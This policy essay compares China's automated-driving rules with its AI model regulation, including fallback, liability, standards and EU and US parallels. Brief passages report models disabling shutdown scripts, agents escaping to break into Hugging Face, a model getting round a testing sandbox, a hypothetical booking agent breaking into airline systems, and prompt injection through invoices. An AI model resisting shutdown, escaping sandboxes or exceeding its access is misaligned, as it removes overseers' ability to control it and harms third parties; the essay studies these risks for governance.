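The binding rules contain only a narrow version of this feature. Article 14 of the 2023 measures requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. No known rule requires an AI agent to reach a safe state when it malfunctions.

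TC260's draft guide goes further. Where an AI application affects life or property, it recommends planning for one-click takeover by a person, a return to an earlier version and an emergency shutdown. After a serious incident, a company should ideally also be able to switch to a backup service. If people interact with a machine physically, they should have an easy way to turn it off by hand.

None of these is as clear as stopping a car. A stationary car can still cause a crash, but it can't drive into anyone. Engineers can therefore aim to stop the car after almost any failure, whereas the safe state for an AI model depends on what it was doing.

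Suspending the service is the most obvious option, and it works well for a chatbot that has started giving dangerous answers, but it can cause problems when an agent is in the middle of a task. If a company suspends an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system, doctors may find half the records in each system. Suspension also can't undo an email the agent has sent, and it doesn't affect copies of an open-weight model. TC260 recognises part of this problem in its draft guide, which recommends that companies let users move elsewhere before permanently retiring an AI service, because a sudden stop could endanger people, property or society.

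Withdrawing tool access is more precise. The agent can still read files and explain what it has done, but it can no longer delete records or make payments. This is probably the best first response to most agent failures. It helps little if the danger lies in the model's answers, such as instructions for making a pathogen. The agent may also have started programs that keep running after it loses access.

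Restoring an earlier version makes sense if an update caused the fault. If a company's new model starts ignoring users' instructions, last month's model may be much safer. But the old version may have the same hidden fault, or a security flaw that the update was meant to repair. Other companies may also have built products that work only with the new version.

It is also harder to tell when an agent should begin the fallback. A car can measure its speed, detect fog and check its brakes, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may have no signal that anything is wrong. A person may also need much longer to take over from an agent than from a car. A driver can look at the road, but an employee may have to work out what the agent has done to thousands of files over the past nine hours.

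A company can't rely on the model to perform its own fallback. Some models have reportedly disabled shutdown scripts, so the fallback controls need to run on a separate system that the model cannot change.

### Producer responsibility

Article 9 of the 2023 measures makes the provider of a generative AI service responsible as the producer of its content. If a chatbot generates something illegal, the company is accountable to the regulator, much as a carmaker would be under the draft traffic law if its ADS ran a red light.

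This feature is only partly present in the AI model rules because victims have a weaker position. Someone injured by a defective car can claim against its manufacturer without proving fault. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026, someone harmed by an AI model can claim against its provider only if the provider was at fault.

It can also be hard to decide who the producer is. Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to book flights, and the agent breaks into an airline's computers to find a seat. The developer trained the model, the travel agency gave it permissions and an employee wrote the instructions. A rule like the one in the draft traffic law would hold one of the companies responsible unless it proved that its system had nothing to do with the violation. This would work best for a company that both trains and runs the agent, and less well for the developer of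 an open-weight model, who may not know that the travel agency is using it.

Both fields have proposals to help victims before anyone settles who is to blame. Article 99 of the draft Road Traffic Safety Law would create compulsory insurance for automated vehicles. TC260's draft guide encourages companies, but does not require them, to arrange unconditional relief in advance for major accidents that hurt people. TC260's reason is that responsibility is difficult to assign when AI is hard to explain and sometimes hallucinates.

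### Standards for AI in vehicles

The two fields increasingly deal with the same technology. Older driving systems use separate pieces of software to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route, but engineers train newer, end-to-end systems as a whole.

The China Automotive Technology and Research Center (CATARC) describes two approaches to end-to-end automated driving in *端到端驾驶自动化系统术语定义与架构研究报告* (2026). Vision-language-action models are designed mainly to interpret and reason about a scene, for example to work out what a police officer's gesture means. World models predict how the scene will develop, such as whether a cyclist is about to swerve. CATARC expects developers to combine the two and to use the knowledge of general-purpose models in driving.

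CATARC lists opaque decisions, hallucinations and unpredictable behaviour as dangers, all familiar to people who test chatbots. It concludes that functional tests and a single approval are not enough, and that regulators should also assess the model's capabilities, the behaviour of the whole system and the risks in actual use. It also wants third parties to assess algorithms, because carmakers often know less about the safety of driving software than the suppliers who wrote it.

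On 10 November 2026, the vehicle standards committee published six drafts on AI in vehicles for comment. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists them:

| Plan number | Subject |
|---|---|
| 20262491-Z-339 | Developing end-to-end models |
| 20262492-Z-339 | Testing driving automation with an end-to-end architecture |
| 20262493-Z-339 | Information security: requirements and tests |
| 20262494-Z-339 | Risk assessment and governance |
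| 20262495-Z-339 | Data security: requirements and tests |
| 20262496-Z-339 | AI driving automation systems: requirements and tests |

All six would become non-binding GB/Z documents. They apply to driver assistance as well as to ADS. Information security, data security and risk assessment are also central to TC260's general AI standards, so the concepts overlap. The titles alone do not show that the vehicle committee copied TC260. Stronger evidence would be a vehicle standard that used TC260's five risk grades instead of the car industry's A-to-D scale.

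GB/Z 265-2026, already in force as guidance, gives principles for managing the risks of AI in transport throughout a system's life. The transport authorities prepared it, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued it on 27 August 2026. It covers transport in general and does not create an approval process for automated vehicles.

GB/Z 265-2026 has a more specific connection to TC260. TC260's draft guide of January 2026 belongs to a planned series, with general documents for all industries and additional ones for particular sectors. The Chinese titles of the guide and GB/Z 265-2026 both contain the phrase 应用安全指引 ("application safety guidelines"). The China Transport Telecommunications and Information Center also helped draft TC260's guide. GB/Z 265-2026 may therefore be the transport document in the series, or at least have come from the same plan.

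However, the connection is an inference, because the phrase is an obvious title for such a document. The transport ministry also had its own reasons to write guidance. SESEC reports that in September 2025 the ministry and six other agencies issued opinions on using AI in transport, aiming for extensive use in typical settings by 2027.

The government is promoting this technology while writing the safety guidance. In June 2026, Yicai reported that the transport ministry and four other departments were encouraging companies to develop and test large end-to-end driving models. The ministry's *“人工智能+交通运输”典型应用场景建设指引（第一批）* (2026), a guide to AI projects in transport, supports testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads, the same three methods that GB 44721-2026 uses. It also encourages developers to use AI to generate rare and extreme test situations.

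Some vehicle standards are also labelled as AI standards. In April 2026, MIIT issued two standards on simulated tests for driverless vehicles, SJ/T 12112.1 and 12112.2, whose titles begin with "Artificial intelligence". Code of China's *Intelligence grading of artificial intelligence terminal* (2026) describes GB/Z 177.7-2026, a document on car cockpits in a general series on AI devices. That document grades how intelligent a cockpit is, so it offers little evidence of how regulators approach safety.

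### Do the same people write both sets of standards?

Different committees are in charge. The vehicle committee's subcommittee on connected vehicles drafted GB 44721-2026 and the six documents on vehicle AI. TC260 writes the standards that the CAC uses for chatbots. But several organisations work in both fields:

- **CAICT**, the MIIT-linked academy whose industry alliance organised the Chinese AI companies' safety commitments, took part in the UN negotiations on automated driving.
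- **MIIT's Science and Technology Department** drafted a guide to AI industry standards in January 2024, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. It also prepared the October 2026 draft guide to standards for connected vehicles, ifeng reported.
- **The China Electronics Standardization Institute**, which belongs to MIIT, is the first organisation in the list of drafters of TC260's guide on AI applications.
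- **Xiaomi** helped draft both that guide and the mandatory standard for Level 2 driver assistance. Huawei, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, also worked on the guide.

CAICT is the most interesting case because it has worked both on how carmakers should demonstrate safety and on what AI developers should promise. The Science and Technology Department is weaker evidence, since it coordinates standards for many of MIIT's industries. Large organisations also have many teams, so the Xiaomi engineers who worked on driver monitoring may never have met the colleagues who worked on TC260's guide.

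These connections make it easier for ideas to travel between the fields. They don't establish that a particular idea did.

### Copying or coincidence?

No known rule for frontier models copies a provision from GB 44721-2026 or the UN rules behind it. To show direct transfer, we would need either copied text or a body that applied its work on vehicles to AI models.

GB/Z 265-2026 is the document most likely to contain reused material, and that material would have moved from general AI guidance into transport. CATARC's concern with hallucinations also applies an idea from AI model research to cars. The documents are therefore better evidence that AI governance is influencing vehicle standards than the reverse.

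Most of the other similarities are what we would expect from any safety regulator. Aircraft carry flight recorders, factory machines have emergency stop buttons, and drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine. An official could easily decide that an AI agent needs logs and an off switch without knowing anything about automated driving.

TC260's draft guide, for example, recommends testing that AI-controlled physical devices avoid unplanned collisions and don't shake violently or keep freezing. These checks make as much sense for a warehouse robot as for a car.

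The top four of TC260's five risk grades are "general", "larger", "major" and "especially major", the same terms Chinese law uses to classify emergencies such as floods and industrial accidents. TC260 probably took them from emergency management rather than the car industry, whose scale uses letters and measures different things.

Vehicle and AI model rules share a path from guidance to mandatory standards because the same Standardization Law covers both fields and SAMR numbers the national standards for both, so neither field had to copy the other. The pattern is distinctively Chinese, but it determines how officials can make a rule binding, not which dangers they choose to regulate.

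### The seven verdicts

| Feature | Verdict for AI models | Supporting document | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance that becomes mandatory | Present, for labelling | GB 45438-2025 | A mandatory standard on dangerous capabilities |
| Local trials before national rules | Absent | 2023 measures, which applied nationwide at once | A trial with limited users or tasks, whose results go to the regulator |
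| Approval before release | Partly present: content is checked, dangerous capabilities are not | Article 17 of the 2023 measures; GB/T 45654-2025 | Tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards withstand attack |
| Safety case and company audit | Absent | The filing requirements include neither; TC260's draft guide proposes maturity ratings | An argument that severe risks are acceptably low, and an inspection of the developer |
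| Event records open to the authorities | Partly present | Articles 14 and 19 of the 2023 measures; Cybersecurity Law | A log of an agent's actions, permissions and human approvals |
| Required safe fallback | Partly present, for illegal content | Article 14 of the 2023 measures | Withdrawing tools, suspending the service or restoring an earlier version |
| Producer responsibility | Partly present: strong for content, weaker for compensation | Article 9 of the 2023 measures; Supreme People's Court opinion of September 2026 | A named company that answers for what an agent does |

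## Is it sound to predict AI rules from vehicle rules?

The gaps between China's vehicle rules and its AI model rules could close over time. To predict that they will, someone needs an argument like this:

1. China has regulated automated driving through trials, standards and approval before sale.
2. The same state bodies, with the same habits, shape its AI policy.
3. Frontier AI resembles automated driving in the ways that made these methods suitable.
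4. China will therefore regulate frontier AI in the same way.

Predicting AI rules from vehicle rules assumes that frontier AI resembles driving. This assumption is easy to leave out, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Vehicle rules are a reasonable guide to which legal instruments China will use for AI, but a poor guide to which dangers it will regulate or when.

Wang and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They conclude that China should legislate on AI in phases, building on local experiments and rules for particular sectors, but this is more advice than forecast. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) tries to forecast future rules by tracing where each part of China's existing AI rules came from and projecting the pattern forward. He does not cover local rules on automated vehicles.

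### Did China really use trials, standards and approval?

Wang and colleagues describe China moving from research support to city road tests in 2018, then to national standards and commercial services from 2021. By August 2024 the authorities had issued 16,000 test permits and opened 32,000 km of public roads for testing.

This is a good description of what happened. The paper's claim that national policy is based on evidence from the city trials is harder to believe. National ministries issued their first road-testing rules in 2018, only months after Beijing issued its own, when there was little trial evidence to learn from. The timing of the 2026 standard raises the same doubt. China did use trials, standards and approval, but it is much less clear that each step led to the next.

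### Do the same bodies make both sets of rules?

Some of the agencies that regulate automated vehicles also regulate AI. The industry ministry (MIIT) and the police ministry signed the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes along with the internet regulator, the CAC. The market regulator, SAMR, issues national standards in both fields and also works on international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) cites SAMR figures showing that 29 of the 78 cover general subjects such as data governance and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities.

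MIIT leads on cars, while the CAC leads on public AI services. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* identifies the CAC as the main body writing and enforcing AI rules, while MIIT oversees the industry, technical standards and industrial uses. Sheehan found that the CAC writes the drafts, often with help from experts at other ministries' think tanks, and brings in the other ministries as co-signatories at the end. MIIT's signature on a chatbot rule is therefore weak evidence that anyone drew on the ministry's experience with cars when writing it.

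The CAC also tends to reuse its own regulatory tools. In 2021 it created an algorithm registry, where companies describe how they train and use an algorithm and submit a security self-assessment. It then reused the registry for deepfakes and generative AI. Some companies had to file more than five times for a single app, once for each algorithm. If CAC officials started to worry about biological weapons, they would probably add questions to this filing before they adopted the safety case used by carmakers.

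The best argument for predicting AI rules from vehicle rules is that the CAC may not stay in charge of AI. Sheehan points out that it mainly controls online content, and doubts that it can keep its lead as regulation moves on to vehicles, finance and frontier research. He expects MIIT to gain influence over industrial uses. If MIIT took over the testing of frontier models, the vehicle rules would become a much better guide to AI rules.

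Another agency is involved in the planned AI law. In November 2026, according to Caixin, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the government would sum up its experience of governing AI as it sped up work on the law. This fits China's habit of gaining practical experience before writing laws, but Wang was referring to experience with AI in general, not cars specifically.

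Predictions about this law have a poor record. In June 2023 the State Council said it would start preparing a draft that year. According to MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, people once expected the law in 2024, but China moved towards a patchwork of sectoral rules and technical standards instead.

Sheehan's other main forecast, that China would keep issuing rules on particular kinds of AI, has held up well. China Briefing describes a "regulatory chain" that runs from recommendation algorithms through deepfakes and chatbots to humanlike AI. So far, each AI rule has been a fairly good guide to the next, even without any knowledge of vehicle rules.

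### Software and physical machines

China's Supreme People's Court addressed both deepfakes and automated driving in a single opinion in September 2026, as ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026) reports. But the court applies a harsher standard to AI in physical machines than to software, according to Yablonskaya.

This is direct evidence against the assumption that China sees frontier AI and driving as similar problems, but it concerns who pays after harm, not what a company must do before release. The official commentary also says that as a system becomes more autonomous, its developers and providers owe a higher duty of care relative to its users. A court might therefore expect more care from the developer of an agent that works alone overnight than from the developer of a chatbot.

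### Harm that nobody can count

A car crash happens at a known time and place, and the police can count the deaths. But if an AI model helps someone plan an attack, investigators may never learn that it was involved. The worst harms from AI, such as an engineered epidemic, may never have happened.

A regulator can learn very little from a lack of disasters. If frontier AI had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 90 percent. If the annual risk were 5 percent, the chance would still be about 60 percent. After ten years without a catastrophe, officials would hardly know which of the two risks they faced.

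China issued its Level 3 standard before consumers could buy a Level 3 car, so it did not wait for a series of crashes. Near misses with AI are also becoming visible. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions two. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got round a British testing sandbox.

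A regulator could collect such cases, as aviation authorities collect near misses between aircraft. This would work quite well for loss of control if small escapes come before large ones, but less well for biological weapons, where the first visible event might be the attack itself.

### No competent and attentive driver

An automated car should drive at least as well as a good human driver, but an AI model that can answer questions about pathogens becomes dangerous if it matches a good human expert. Regulators therefore can't simply reuse the human benchmark for such models, and need to decide how much help with pathogens a model may give.

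DeepSeek has proposed one answer in the risk policy it published on 3 December 2026. As 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company compares each new model with existing ones in four areas of risk:

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
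| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below frontier models that companies offer only through controlled channels | Extra analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards and approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Evidence of an adequate safety margin below the red lines |

This is a sensible benchmark because it measures what a release would add to existing dangers. If anyone can already download a model that explains a particular attack, releasing a second one adds less danger.

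The benchmark rises as more dangerous models are released. If each new open model is 10 percent more dangerous than the last, no single release looks alarming, but the tenth is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point. The red lines should prevent this, but DeepSeek decides where to draw them and whether it has crossed one. The driving benchmark doesn't have this problem because new car releases don't make good drivers more dangerous.

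A driving system also has limits that a general-purpose model lacks. A carmaker can restrict its system to motorways below 80 km/h. An AI company could similarly restrict an agent, for example by letting it read a hospital's appointment list but not its prescriptions. This works when the company runs the agent itself, but not when people can download the model and connect it to whatever they like.

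### Copies that nobody can recall

The authorities check a new car before sale and its maker can recall it later, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. According to 刘, DeepSeek acknowledges that it has less control after releasing weights, and that the download does not include the safeguards on its servers. It therefore tests models intended for open release without those safeguards.

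Publishing weights is a convenient point for a check because a developer uploads them once, whereas a carmaker sells hundreds of thousands of cars of one model. DeepSeek already requires its ethics committee to approve open releases at L2 and above. The committee has at least seven members, from departments including management, safety, law and products. The state could require a similar decision from people who do not work for the company. This check would need to be stricter than the one for cars because published weights cannot be recalled.

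A check at release would cover Chinese companies that publish their models openly. It would miss stolen weights, foreign models that people have already downloaded, and anything a company does with a model before release. The vehicle rules offer little guidance on harm before release, because an ADS does most of its harm on the road rather than in the laboratory.

### Competition with the United States

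China has less to lose from strict rules on cars than from strict rules on frontier AI. Safety rules help its carmakers sell abroad, and a robotaxi that arrives a year late mostly costs its maker money. Frontier AI matters more to the contest with the United States, so officials find it harder to accept a rule that holds back a leading model.

Some evidence suggests that concerns about industry and growth weaken China's AI rules. Sheehan lists global leadership in AI among the main goals of China's AI governance. The April 2023 draft rules on generative AI required output to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot could guarantee. After a debate about the cost to industry, the government issued a much less restrictive final version. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that frontier safety came second to development and growth.

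Competition can also make governments more careful. The Straits Times reported that on 13 September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security in every area. But fear of foreign models mainly gives China a reason to protect infrastructure such as its power grid, not necessarily to restrict its own developers.

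Competition is therefore a good reason to doubt that China will copy the slowest and most expensive parts of vehicle approval in its AI rules. It is a weaker reason to doubt that China will require logs, incident reports and company audits, which cost little compared with training a frontier model.

### Why were the chatbot rules so much faster?

China took years to write a mandatory standard for automated driving but only months to regulate chatbots:

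| | Automated driving | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Beijing's road-testing rules, December 2017 | Launch of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 |
| First national text | Road-testing rules, 2018 | Draft measures, 11 April 2023 |
| Binding national rules take effect | GB 44721-2026, 1 July 2027 | Interim measures, 15 August 2023 |
| Time from start to effect | About nine and a half years | Eight and a half months |

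The table exaggerates the difference. From the beginning, companies needed permits to test automated cars on public roads, so those cars were already subject to some rules while the standard was being prepared. Chatbots also reached millions of people almost at once, whereas Level 3 cars are still rare.

The CAC also had a head start. Sheehan dates the Communist Party's concern about deepfakes to between 2017 and 2019. The CAC finished its deepfake rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, and the first draft rules on generative AI covered almost the same ground. Rules for recommendation algorithms also took longer than those for chatbots. The party turned against ByteDance's news apps in 2017, and the rules came out at the end of 2021. It would be fairer to say that China needs about four years to regulate a new online danger and can then adapt the rules within months.

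China has so far been slower to address severe AI risks than to respond to chatbots. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, included loss of control in its first AI safety framework in September 2024, saying that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later it added preventing loss of control to its principles, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked this to human survival.

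In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, The Straits Times reports, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. This is the closest China has come to requiring a fallback for agents, but it is still far from a pass-or-fail test for models. Standards may follow, as AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major standards body identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards.

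The estimate of how long that takes depends heavily on which precedent is used. Labelling went from a non-binding guide to mandatory rules in about two years. If rules on loss of control had moved at that pace from September 2024, they would have become binding in October 2026. At the pace of automated driving, they would become binding in 2034. A method that can be off by seven years is of little use for planning, particularly in a field that changes as fast as frontier AI.

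### Would another field fit better?

Financial AI has some advantages as a precedent because it is software, it acts faster than people can supervise it, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Wang and colleagues describe two cases that went quite differently.

Robo-advisors, programs that give investment advice, appeared in China in 2014 and grew quickly under loose rules. After frequent failures from 2016 onwards, regulators shut down nearly all third-party robo-advisors and strictly limited those run by banks.

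China responded more carefully to program trading, in which algorithms buy and sell securities. In 2024 the securities regulator issued rules on monitoring, reporting and closer scrutiny to prevent market manipulation and instability, which can build up unnoticed until prices collapse.

The trading rules are a better guide than the vehicle rules for AI agents that companies run on their own servers. Suppose 1,000 firms use agents built on the same model, and a flaw makes the model obey instructions hidden in invoices. Inspecting one agent before sale might not reveal the problem. A regulator that knew which firms were running which model, and received reports of strange payments, could spot the pattern and order all the firms to stop using it.

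Robo-advisors are a more worrying precedent because they suggest that China may tolerate a risky technology until it fails and then shut most of it down. That approach is bearable when the harm is lost savings, which a court can order someone to repay, but a shutdown would come too late if a model had already helped someone make a pathogen.

For severe AI risks that nobody has yet seen, the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes are a closer match than those for cars or finance. Under China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, a laboratory needs official approval for experiments on highly pathogenic microbes, even if it never sells a product and has never had an accident. A similar rule for AI would cover the months when only a developer's own staff can use a model, a period that the 2023 measures on generative AI leave out.

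Although the comparison with laboratories fits well, it is more useful for deciding what China should do than for predicting what it will do. Chinese regulators have a list of dangerous microbes, but no such list exists for the abilities of AI models. There is also no public sign that the CAC or MIIT plans to regulate AI companies like laboratories.

### The same prediction in Europe

We can also test the argument on the EU, which requires approval before a manufacturer can sell a car. If the argument is sound, we would expect the EU to require approval for frontier models too.

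The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. They have had other duties under the Act since August 2025, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

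On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*. It can demand information, impose fines and, if necessary, restrict a model or order its withdrawal. A prediction from the vehicle rules would again have been wrong, because national authorities approve cars while the Commission supervises these models itself.

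Predictions based on the vehicle rules would have been more accurate about the content of the duties. An AI developer has to assess its risks, document its reasoning and keep watching for problems after release, much as the maker of an automated driving system does.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, are closer to product approval because providers must complete a conformity assessment before sale. But the EU has delayed these rules, and Mills reports that the deadlines are now December 2027 and August 2028.

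EU lawmakers also kept vehicles largely outside the AI Act. They left automated driving to the existing approval system and told the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes future vehicle rules. In the EU, as in China, AI rules seem to be shaping vehicle rules more than the other way round.

### The same prediction in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal officials mostly step in afterwards. We would therefore expect no approval requirement for frontier models, some accident reporting and a large role for the states.

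Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act makes a company wait for approval. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

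The prediction fails in other ways. US federal law does not require a carmaker to explain in writing why its ADS is safe, and the bills that would change this have not passed. Yet California already requires AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally, and China has no comparable rule on this.

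Independent audits are an even clearer case in which vehicle rules fail to predict AI rules. US carmakers certify their own cars, but Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The federal government has also asked for auditors. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six leading American AI companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If they meet that deadline, they will have outside auditors six months before China starts inspecting carmakers under GB 44721-2026. But unlike carmakers in China, they can withdraw from their commitments.

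### What can three cases prove?

The table shows how well each jurisdiction's vehicle rules would have predicted its binding rules for frontier AI:

| Feature | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Partly right: the CAC checks content only | Wrong: no approval | Right: no approval |
| Written safety argument | Wrong: required for cars from 2027, but not for models | Right: required for both | Wrong: required by states for models, but not by federal law for cars |
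| Incident reports | Partly right: limited to illegal content | Right | Right |
| Lead regulator | Wrong: CAC, not MIIT | Wrong: Commission, not national authorities | Partly right: states also license driverless cars, but vehicle safety standards are federal |

In total, four predictions were right, three were partly right and five were wrong. The exact score means little because choosing different features would change it. The prediction about incident reporting was the most accurate, probably because almost every safety regulator wants to hear about accidents.

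Judging by the known binding rules, a forecaster who used vehicle rules to predict whether AI would need approval before release would have been wrong about China and the EU. A forecaster who knew nothing about automated driving, and guessed that no government would make companies pass a test of dangerous capabilities before release, would have been right in all three places.

Even correct predictions in all three jurisdictions would have been weak evidence. If a prediction about approval has a 50 percent chance of being right by luck, it will be right in all three one time in eight. The three cases are also not independent, because all three jurisdictions helped write the same UN vehicle rules and their officials read each other's AI laws.

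The prediction also depends on the choice of vehicles, because the product can matter as much as a country's regulatory tradition. The United States lets carmakers certify their own cars, but it requires federal approval for new medicines and aircraft designs. Someone who started from medicines would have wrongly predicted that American AI companies need permission to release a model.

A better test would cover a dozen countries and several technologies, and forecasters would record their predictions before the AI rules came out. China's promised AI law and safety standards offer a chance to start. Someone who trusts the vehicle precedent should be willing to predict now whether these rules will require a safety case, and by what year.
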